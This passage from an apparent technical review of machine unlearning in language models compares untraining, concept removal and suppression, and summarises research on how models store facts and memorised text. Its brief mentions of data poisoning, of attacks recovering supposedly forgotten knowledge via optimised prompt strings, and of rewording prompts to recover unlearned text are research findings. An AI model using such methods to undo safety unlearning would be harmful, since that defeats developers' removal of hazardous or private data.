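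These formulas suit classifiers, which give one label per input. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extend the idea to language models by measuring how a model's predictions change when one document is left out of training. They wanted to exclude what they call common memorisation. Most other measures rise with how often a text occurs, so they capture familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates as well as anything peculiar to one document.

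A fact about a former chief executive is public knowledge of this kind. Suppose 1,000 training documents name her, and the ten newspaper articles are among them. Suppose also that after training on $n$ such documents, the share of training runs that produce a model able to name her is

$$p(n)=\frac{n}{n+20}$$

The formula and the numbers derived from it are invented for illustration. The formula assumes that every document counts equally and that a model that has seen none of them never guesses the name.

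| Training data | Documents naming her | Share of runs that can name her |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 1,000 | 98.039% |
| Without one article | 999 | 98.037% |
| Without the forget set (reference for untraining) | 990 | 98.020% |
| Without any document that names her (reference for concept removal) | 0 | 0% |

The memorisation score of one article is $p(1000)-p(999)$, or about 0.00002. Its cross-influence on any of the other 999 documents is the same, since they all support the same answer. Untraining the ten articles would lower the share by about 0.02 percentage points, so leaving the model unchanged would give almost exactly the right result. Concept removal would have to lower the share from 98% to zero and undo the effect of 990 documents that the developer never supplied.

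The same ten articles might also be the only documents that mention where she went to school. For that fact, $p(10)$ is 33% and $p(0)$ is zero. Untraining would remove the fact entirely, as concept removal would, because the forget set would contain every example of it.

The invented figures also show a limit of the memorisation score. The 1,000 individual scores add up to only about 0.02, although the documents together account for the whole 98%. Triantafillou and colleagues write that if a forget set contains only examples with very low scores, the right way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged. This is true only if enough similar examples remain outside the forget set. If the forget set held all 1,000 documents, every score would still be tiny, but the reference model, retrained without them, could not name her.

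The same issue arises with models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Formally, the two inequalities above already hold between a model trained with the record and one trained without it. A developer who has to untrain one record from such a model can therefore do nothing and still meet the definition.

The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. With $\delta=0$, the standard bound for $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one record, the bound is 1 for the ten articles, which allows some results to be 2.7 times as likely. For all 1,000 documents, the bound is 100 and the allowed factor is about $10^{43}$, which is no meaningful guarantee. A differentially private model can therefore still produce the chief executive's name, and concept removal would have to change the model substantially.

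### A stricter use of the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept the same formal definition but use the word "unlearning" for the opposite side of the distinction. They would use "machine unlearning" only for dataset-defined deletion, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. In this kind of deletion, someone specifies the forget set exactly and the result has to be close to the retrained reference. For most other work now called unlearning, Yoon and colleagues prefer words such as suppression, editing, obfuscation and alignment. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, and RMU as obfuscation.

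Some researchers argue that removing a fact or a person from a model is policy-defined, meaning that somebody has to choose what the model should no longer produce. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", for instance, they have to decide whether the model should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Researchers can't determine the scope from the training data, because the scope depends on why someone wants the removal.

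Concept removal is difficult because a developer has to know which documents belong to $S^{\text{full}}$. The set might contain only documents that state that Paris is the capital of France. It might also contain a guidebook that places the Eiffel Tower in the French capital and a map that places it in Paris, since a model could infer the fact from the two together. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a sample does not determine the concept. The ten newspaper articles could be samples of one name, of the company's history or of business news in general.

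Once someone has drawn the boundary, however, concept removal has a definite target and amounts to dataset-defined deletion of $S^{\text{full}}$. The two papers therefore disagree more about vocabulary than about the problem. They still disagree about how often anyone can draw a sensible boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general abilities, such as an image model's ability to detect edges, because these can come from many different training examples and may have no natural $S^{\text{full}}$.

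Dataset-defined deletion can also require much more than it did for the ten articles. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions generated by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to remove the traces. If the developer checks only whether the model still solves the problems in the traces, it could pass the check by refusing them. The model would keep its improved mathematical ability, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability, meaning one that came from the forget set but extends beyond its examples.

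Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model solves 60% of new competition problems and that a model retrained without the traces would solve 45%. An unlearned model should also solve about 45%. If it still solves 60%, the developer has kept the benefit of the unauthorised data. If it solves none, the method has destroyed ability that came from legitimate sources. Yoon and colleagues accept that successful deletion may make a model worse at something useful. They recommend testing the unlearned model on new problems and comparing its results with the retrained model's.

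Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to cause bad behaviour later, provides evidence on derived capabilities. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour even though the forget set included every example that caused it. An incomplete forget set therefore can't be the only reason unlearning methods fail.

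### Objections to the retraining standard

Yoon and colleagues defend a definition of unlearning based on retraining, even though developers can rarely retrain a large model. They argue that the difficulty of retraining does not change the goal. Where retraining is impossible, they would accept a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training. A saved copy works for data that a developer added late, but it works badly for a fact that occurs throughout the original training text, because no useful copy predates that fact.

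Users see only what a model produces, so a reliable refusal to answer may be enough when the purpose is only to control outputs, as Yoon and colleagues accept. But a refusal that holds for a fixed list of prompts can fail when someone rewords the question, trains the model a little further or compresses its weights. It also leaves derived capabilities unchanged.

The retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It may invent an answer where it lacks information, or give the right answer because the information also occurs outside the forget set. Yoon and colleagues regard both as proper results of deletion, and treat a requirement that the model not answer as a separate matter of policy. Their position is consistent, but their definition offers little to someone who wants a fact removed, because a developer could carry out machine unlearning perfectly and the model would still name the former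 chief executive.

Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each label comes with a stated guarantee and a reference model that the result should resemble. Triantafillou and colleagues are more doubtful about the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". A method given ten articles might change nothing, remove only the effect of those articles or remove the whole subject, and "data unlearning" could describe any of these outcomes. Qualifiers help only if a paper also names its reference model, and almost any terms would work if it does.

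### Removal and suppression

Untraining and concept removal differ in how much a model should lose. Whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it is a separate question. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, classifies them by which of these two outcomes their designers intended. The removal-intended methods include gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. The suppression-intended methods include training a model to answer "I don't know", adding instructions to the user's prompt, and RMU.

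Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and its variants mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. They describe an experiment with questions about three groups of fictitious authors: those the model should forget, those it should retain and those it had never seen. All three groups had similar hidden representations at first. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen groups were still close together, but the forgotten group had moved far away. If the model had lost every trace of the forgotten group, its representations of that group should have resembled those of the never-seen group.

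In related tests, researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary one, and the model got worse at the ordinary question too. Ren and colleagues infer that the forgotten material triggers responses that make the model appear ignorant. The experiments show that the model differs from the retrained reference, but they don't quite prove that the answers are still in the weights, since a method could destroy an answer and also leave the question with an unusual representation.

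Recovering the answers is more direct evidence that a model still has the knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite an attack by Yuan and others that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings of text to the prompts. Some stronger attacks adjust the numerical vectors that represent the prompt instead of its words. These attacks can make a model produce text it never learned, so their success is weak evidence that the knowledge remained.

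With some unlearning methods, a model that has unlearned instructions for theft may also stop giving instructions for making a bomb. Triantafillou and colleagues treat this as concept removal, in which the model loses the wider ability to respond harmfully, but Ren and colleagues think the method may be suppressing anything that resembles the forget set. Refusals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the model would refuse in both cases.

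In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "removal" more narrowly, only for methods that exclude chosen data from training or come with a proof that the result is similar to excluding it. They therefore class NPO as suppression, although Ren and colleagues classify it as removal-intended. The narrower usage is safer for anyone who must promise a regulator that data is gone, because it depends on what a method can guarantee rather than on what its designers intended.

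Bogen and colleagues also distinguish three things a developer might try to remove. Observed information is data the model was trained on, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what the model can derive from patterns in that data but that the data doesn't state. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of the two, such as knowledge of Marie Curie, artistic styles, toxicity and mathematical reasoning. They admit they can't say exactly where latent information ends and a higher-order concept begins.

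Removal in their sense can act directly only on observed information. Explicit factual knowledge doesn't fit neatly into any one of these classes. Each of the 1,000 sentences naming the chief executive is observed information, but the model generalised from them to be able to name her in answer to a new question.

A developer can also remove data successfully and still get the unwanted output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey, apparently because people had shared personal photographs from places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas resembles a perfect retrained reference for removing unlicensed pictures, but it would not work as a reference for removing the character because pictures of him remain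 in the training data.

The user can supply missing information as well. In another case from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without one person's records, but the model still learns from the records of similar people. A user who enters that person's address and other details may get a correct inference about the person's health. Deleting more of that person's data would not prevent this, because none is left in the model.

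Suppression has a weakness too, because a system may have to keep information in order to block it. For example, a filter that stops pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him. A company could therefore meet a demand for suppression by keeping the same data that it would have to delete under a demand for removal.

### Which definition fits which request

Concept removal fits explicit factual knowledge best, because the person making the request usually cares whether the model can give the answer, not which documents it learned it from. Untraining is enough only when the forget set contains nearly every source of the fact. Concept removal fits poorly when a fact is closely tied to others, because somebody has to decide whether to remove those too. It also fits poorly when a fact needs correcting. A company that wants the model to name its new chief executive needs an edit as well as a removal,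 because a model trained without any mention of the old one would not necessarily know the new one.

Untraining suits private data when the complaint is that a developer used a person's records without consent. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant to that complaint. Another person may want to stop strangers from getting her phone number from the model. If the number appeared on one page of the training data, untraining that page will usually be enough. If it appeared on 50 pages and she can list only three, she needs concept removal or, failing that, suppression. Neither untraining nor concept removal prevents the model from inferring something about her from other people's data.

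For copyrighted text, untraining works best on an obscure passage that the model could have learned only from copies in the forget set. It is likely to have a high memorisation score, and the retrained reference could not recite it. The opening of a famous novel may also appear in reviews, study guides and quotation sites, so removing the publisher's copy might change very little. A request to remove a character such as Spider-Man is a request for concept removal. Bogen and colleagues note that removing too little leaves examples of people in Halloween costumes in the data, while removing everything connected with comic books and spiders removes far more than intended.

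Removing harmful behaviour is closest to concept removal, because developers have samples of abuse and want to remove the whole tendency. But it may lack a usable $S^{\text{full}}$. A model trained without a single insult might be unable to recognise one, so it would be a poor standard for a chatbot that has to deal with angry customers. Suppression will often match the developer's aim better. Concept removal is also difficult to apply to hazardous knowledge, because the relevant documents are hard to list. As Bogen and colleagues observe, a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and few developers would want to leave such a course out of training.

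## How models store facts and how they store memorised text

A publisher might want a model to stop reciting a novel but not mind if it can still name the hero's school. Removing only the text is easier if the model stores the wording and the fact in different weights. Researchers have mostly studied factual recall and recitation separately, by altering a model's internal calculations while it runs and recording how the output changes.

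### Following a factual question through a model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The model predicts the next word at the last position, "downtown", several words after the building's name. Somewhere in between, it has to retrieve what its weights store about the Space Needle.

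To find out where this happens, Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing, which runs the model on the same prompt three times. In the normal run, they save every hidden representation. In the noisy run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which obscures which building the prompt is about, so the model will probably give a wrong answer. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden representation with the copy saved from the normal run. If this makes "Seattle" more probable than in the noisy run, that representation carries information the answer depends on.

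Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the normal run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the noisy run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,h}[o]$ its probability when they restore the representation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are then

$$\text{TE}=\mathbb{P}[o]-\mathbb{P}_*[o]\qquad\qquad\text{IE}(h)=\mathbb{P}_{*,h}[o]-\mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. Attention mattered more in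 the late layers at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the restored run with the MLP layers held at their noisy values. Restoring a representation in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in a higher layer helped about as much as before. This suggests that the answer depends on how the MLP layers in between process the name. Holding the attention heads at their noisy values did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in a subject and add its properties to the representation, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

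Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the route in more detail. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. Applied to the Space Needle, their account has three steps:

1. Early and middle MLP layers enrich the representation at the last token of "Space Needle" with many things the model has learned about the building.
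2. Attention brings information about the relation, here that the prompt asks for a place, to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position use that information to pick "Seattle" out of the enriched representation.

To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues converted the representation at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, the same way a model converts its final representation into a prediction. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share fell by about 88% when they cancelled the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token, and by less than 30% when they cancelled attention instead.

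They tested the other two steps by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drops in later layers. This suggests that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

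For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the word that an attention layer promoted most strongly at the last position was the model's final answer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention was selecting one property from many rather than copying the top word. Attention heads may also store some facts themselves. In 30.2% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer, and in GPT-J the share was 39.3%.

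These steps partly overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some information about the subject also reaches the words of the relation before it reaches the last position. In a prompt about an athlete, for instance, the words "plays the sport of" can already carry information about the athlete. The size of this effect is uncertain because two of the examples, about Michael Jordan and the baseball player Mike Trout, point in opposite directions. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking attention in some layers can't stop information that has already passed between positions in earlier layers.

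### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues checked their conclusion by trying to change a fact. They treat $W$, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory. The layer turns the last token of a subject into a vector $k$, called the key, and multiplies it by $W$ to get another vector $v$, called the value, which it adds to the representation. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace $W$ with

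$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the added term supplies the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix $C$ records which keys the layer commonly produces on Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps the change small for those keys, so that the edit affects other facts as little as possible. Meng and colleagues call the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. In a test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit.

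Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that many studies use successful edits to check their claims about where facts are stored. A successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one available, or that edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. Geva and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues also showed that editing weights in other places can change a fact.

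An edit only has to make "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" by the last layer, so editing a layer that never held the fact could work if it made that layer's output favour Paris strongly enough. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not that it did so before the edit. The original association might survive elsewhere, which is a problem for erasure methods that use localisation to choose which weights to change.

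The tracing results are still valid despite the objection, because restoring a representation at the subject's last token does bring back much of the answer. But causal tracing shows only where a model uses information during a calculation, and several sets of weights may have supplied that information.

### Differences between model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, old models with similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used a sample of 100 factual sentences that the model completed correctly.

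In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token usually had the largest effect, as in the earlier studies. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues then cancelled the output of five consecutive layers and counted how many of a model's top 50 words still related to the subject. In most Qwen models, the count fell markedly when they cancelled early attention. They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLP layers.

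Another experiment by Choe and colleagues instead suggests that the MLP layers matter more than attention. They restored a representation as before, but kept either the attention output or the MLP output at its noisy value in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the benefit of the restoration by 8.25% when they kept the attention output noisy and by 83.55% when they kept the MLP output noisy. They think this test understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked.

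That may be so, but attention could also be necessary without storing the fact. An MLP layer handles each position separately, so it can't combine "Space" with "Needle" until attention has brought information about both words to one position. If early attention does this, cancelling it would leave the MLP layers without the full name, and the model would fail to produce facts about the building even if the MLP layers stored them all.

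The pattern doesn't follow the model families exactly either. In Qwen models of different sizes, both attention and MLP layers contributed when Choe and colleagues restored them. In the cancellation test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention layers and LLaMA-3.1-8B on early MLP layers. The study gives developers good reason not to assume that a new model works like GPT-2, but it doesn't establish that Qwen stores its facts in attention layers instead of MLP layers.

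### Following a memorised passage

A model that has memorised the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* can continue it from the words "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive". Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that this kind of recitation is more spread out than factual recall, in which a key such as "Space Needle" retrieves a stored value such as its location.

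The researchers trained models in pairs to find out what a model would have done if it had never seen a passage. Both models in a pair started from the same partly trained copy of Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and continued training on otherwise the same text. The researchers inserted passages from web pages published after Pythia's data was collected into the training text of one model, the exposed model. The control model never saw these passages, so any difference between the two should come from the insertions.

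Models needed a good deal of repetition to memorise a passage. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 12 tokens, even under conditions more favourable to memorisation than ordinary training. The original Pythia model did seem to have memorised some passages that occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues found that 54% of these followed a template, such as standard computer code, and 17% continued a pattern, such as a number sequence. The rest were variants of more common texts or combinations of common phrases. A model could produce many of these passages without having memorised them.

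Models also memorised more as they got better at predicting ordinary text. Copies of Pythia from late in training usually memorised longer stretches than early copies, even though both saw the new passages equally often. Shuffling a passage's tokens into a random order made it harder for most models to memorise. If a model simply stored each passage as a string attached to a unique label, model quality and token order should not matter so much.

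### What triggers a recitation

Huang and colleagues next examined how the opening of a passage, which they call the trigger, leads the model to produce the rest. They replaced the hidden representation of one trigger token in one layer with one from unrelated text, then checked whether the model still produced the next memorised token. They repeated this for every trigger token and every layer.

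Some memorised tokens changed when Huang and colleagues replaced representations in the trigger, usually those in the middle layers. Others stayed the same whichever representation they replaced. These often depended on nearer tokens, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one or an object on its verb. Fewer tokens depended on the trigger as the recitation went on. The researchers found no representation in the trigger that determined the whole passage. They suggest that the model memorises information about some of the tokens and fills in the others as it would in any text.

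This differs from factual recall, where one representation at the end of the subject's name accounts for a large part of the answer. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the answer in the factual recall experiments was a single word, and reciting a paragraph takes dozens of predictions in a row. Even if a model stored each word of the paragraph the way it stores a fact, the stored information would probably be spread over many positions.

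Models can also recite memorised text when the prompt's wording is changed, as they can recall facts, but less predictably. The 6.9-billion-parameter model still wrote that the Dursleys were "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the prompt changed their house number to ten or their street to Oak Street. When the prompt renamed them Mr and Mrs Kingsley, the model wrote that they were the proud parents of a baby boy. Recitation survived similar wording more often than random substitutions, but not every time.

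### What recitation borrows from ordinary language ability

If recitation relies on general language ability, a model that has never seen a passage should already have some of what it needs to recite it. Huang and colleagues tested this in 160-million-parameter models by copying representations from the exposed model into the control model. They started with 2,000 memorised tokens and excluded about a quarter, which the control model predicted correctly without the copied representations.

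For each layer $i$, they copied across either the input to an MLP layer or its output. If copying the output makes the control model produce the memorised token, the exposed model has computed something useful up to that point. If copying only the input works as well, the control model's own MLP layer can do the last part of the calculation, although it has never trained on the passage. They measured this with

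$$R_i=\frac{p_{\text{in},i}-p_{\text{none},i}}{p_{\text{out},i}-p_{\text{none},i}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in},i}$ and $p_{\text{out},i}$ are the shares of cases in which the control model produced the memorised token after receiving the input or the output, respectively, and $p_{\text{none},i}$ is the share when it received neither. For example, if these shares were 40%, 60% and 10%, $R_i$ would be 30/50, or 60%, so the control model's own layer could account for 60% of the gain.

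The actual value was above 50% for most MLP layers, and for most attention layers in a matching test. It fell to around 30% in a few low layers, which Huang and colleagues consider the most likely places for memorised information to be stored. The method had little success beyond a token or two. When the researchers required the control model to produce four memorised tokens in a row, copying from a single layer hardly ever worked.

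In another experiment, they froze some of the weights while a 160-million-parameter model trained on the passages. With the attention heads frozen, only the MLP layers could learn, but the model still memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change. The attention patterns it had learned from other text were evidently enough for most of the recitation. This result held only when each passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples. At one in 50,000, the model could not memorise a passage if only its MLP layers or only its attention heads could change.

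Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation. The MLP layers hold about twice as many weights as the attention heads in these models, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, the result indicates that MLP layers play a large part in reciting text as well as in recalling facts, so a developer can't separate the two just by editing only one kind of layer.

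The findings also help to explain why recited text is hard to remove. Huang and colleagues took a 125-million-parameter model that could continue certain 50-token prompts word for word for another 50 tokens, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the continuations. Afterwards, the model still reproduced 19 tokens on average when given the original prompt. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some were shifted to start or stop at a different point, and others had a word replaced with a similar one. The best shifted prompt recovered 35 tokens on average, and the best prompt with a replaced word recovered 31. Pruning a small share of the model's neurons removed more of the text, leaving 4 tokens with the original prompt and 14 with the best shifted one, but it often made the model repeat itself on the altered prompts.

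### Recited passages and guessed passages

A passage can look memorised even when the model mostly predicted it from the opening. For example, if successive lines of a table start with 265, 266 and 267, a model will probably start the next line with 268, whether or not it trained on that table. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) asked whether such passages differ from others in a model's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one.

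Dentan and colleagues used three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For every layer, the attention weights for such a passage form a 64-by-64 grid, which can be treated as an image. They trained small image classifiers to predict a passage's category from these grids. If the classifiers often confuse two categories, the model's attention heads probably process both in much the same way.

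An earlier scheme by Prashanth and others sorted passages into four categories: those the model had not memorised, those with many copies in the training data, those that follow a template or pattern, and a remainder that models seemed to memorise from only a few copies. Dentan and colleagues scored each scheme by its worst category, using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and wrongly includes few other passages. The earlier scheme's worst category was the remainder, which scored 64.7.

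Dentan and colleagues' own scheme has three categories, which are not memorised, guessed and recalled. They call a memorised passage guessed if its opening largely determines at least half of the continuation, and recalled otherwise. This scheme scored 89.0 without using the number of copies of a passage in the training data. Repetition helps a model to memorise a passage, but they found no sign that heavy repetition leads to a different attention mechanism.

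The comparison between 89.0 and 64.7 overstates the new scheme's advantage, because three categories are easier to tell apart than four. Random guessing would score about 33 with three categories and 25 with four. Rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the two results become about 84 and 53, so a clear difference remains. Most of the improvement seems to come from merging categories, since a three-category scheme that kept the older, narrower rule for templates scored 87.7.

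Many guessed passages contain repetitions, which show up as diagonal lines in the attention grids, so it is unsurprising that a classifier can recognise these passages. The classifiers may therefore be detecting a property of the text as much as how the model memorised it.

Dentan and colleagues examined which parts of the grids the classifiers relied on. For guessed passages, these parts were mostly in the lower layers and linked the continuation to similar material in the opening. For recalled passages, they were mostly in the highest layers and linked each token to the few before it, which fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the model fills gaps from the nearby text. This evidence is indirect because Dentan and colleagues didn't switch off those parts of the model to see whether recitation stopped. They also left out the MLP layers, and Huang and colleagues' frozen-weight experiment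 suggests that those layers hold much of the memorised information.

Passages that a model can guess without having memorised them are poor targets for unlearning, because a model retrained without them would often produce them too. A test that counts every exact match will therefore overstate how much a developer has to remove.

### Facts and recited text in the same model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared the two directly. They removed the parts of a model's weights that they expected to serve recitation and measured what happened to its other abilities, including recall of facts. Their method depends on curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If the weights $\theta$ move a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $d$, and the loss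 $L$ is already near a minimum, then

$$L(\theta+\epsilon d)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\,d^{\top}Hd$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and $d^{\top}Hd$ is the curvature in direction $d$. Earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved in some directions, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting the example correctly. Merullo and colleagues argue that these directions differ from one memorised example to the next, so they look flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts.

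Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 texts all depend on one direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each text and so an average of 1. A second direction has a curvature of 50 for one memorised text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.05. A developer who removed directions with low average curvature would therefore keep the first direction and remove the second, which only the memorised text depends on.

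For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix $W$ separately. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded two vectors at each position: $a$, the input to $W$, and $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. Averaging over positions gives

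$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\qquad H_W\approx G\otimes A$$

$H_W$ is the part of $H$ that concerns $W$. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the approximation consists of every product of an entry of $G$ with an entry of $A$. The matrix $A$ has a set of perpendicular directions $v_j$, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\mu_j$ that measures how strongly inputs vary along it. $G$ has corresponding directions $u_i$ with numbers $\lambda_i$, which measure how sensitive the loss is to the output along each. They then rewrite $W$ as a sum of components:

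$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

Each component reads the input along $v_j$ and writes to the output along $u_i$. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues sort the components by this product and keep the largest until they account for a chosen share $\rho$ of the total. They delete the others and put the matrix back together:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in S}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

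where $S$ is the set of components they keep. In a toy case with $\lambda=(4,1)$ and $\mu=(3,1)$, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With $\rho=60\%$, only the component with the product of 12 would remain.

They applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. In layers 23, 24 and 25, they edited the gate and up projections, which are the two of the MLP's three weight matrices that receive its input. They kept 60% of the curvature. The edit needs no forget set, although they used memorised passages to decide which layers to change.

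### What the edit removed

Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of the test passages. Afterwards, it reproduced 3.4% of 48-token continuations from its training data and 16.1% of the last eight tokens of famous quotations. With another method, which trains on a forget set, the figures were 6.0% and 60.0%. The quotations were not in that forget set, so the method had removed little beyond the kind of text it trained on.

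The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8. Its other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Continue a passage word for word | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | Calculate, for example by adding two-digit numbers | 66–74% |
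| Closed-book facts | Answer from what its weights hold | 74–86% |
| Open-book questions | Answer with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logic | Reason from statements or rules in the prompt | 95–106% |

The difference between closed-book and open-book questions matters most for unlearning. The edited model could still understand a question and find the answer in a text, but it had lost some of the answers it used to give from memory. The arithmetic errors were similarly specific. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly got 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

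If facts and recited text used entirely separate weights, the edit should have left the facts alone, and if they depended on the same weights to the same extent, it might have damaged both equally. The damage to facts seems to fall between these two cases, but the tests differ too much to show how separate facts and recited text are. A recitation fails if a single token is wrong, whereas many factual answers are only a token or two long. If the edited model got each token right with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would complete only 17% of eight-token quotations, close to the actual 16.1%, but it would still get 80% of one-token answers right, which is within the range for closed-book facts. Equal damage to every token could therefore produce much of the gap.

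Merullo and colleagues also counted continuations that matched at least three quarters of the original tokens. The edited model produced these for 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations, so most failures involved more than one wrong token. But this looser measure still doesn't make the comparison with facts fair, because one wrong word early in a passage can change everything the model generates after it. A fairer comparison would use facts and passages of equal length that appeared equally often in the training data.

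Other evidence does suggest that models use some of the same components for facts and memorised text. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different kinds of input activated the high-curvature and low-curvature components of the unedited model. Memorised text activated the low-curvature components relatively more than ordinary text did. Closed-book factual questions and arithmetic resembled memorised text, while open-book questions and logic were closer to ordinary text. This measurement doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

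Curvature may not be the only way to find these components. Merullo and colleagues also tried a standard decomposition of the weight matrices that doesn't use the training text. After this edit, the model recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, nearly the same result as before, although its text was occasionally odd. They also acknowledge that low curvature might indicate precise, specialised machinery, perhaps for addition, rather than memorised content. They don't claim that the edit erases anything permanently, since further training may bring memorised text back.

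### Rare facts

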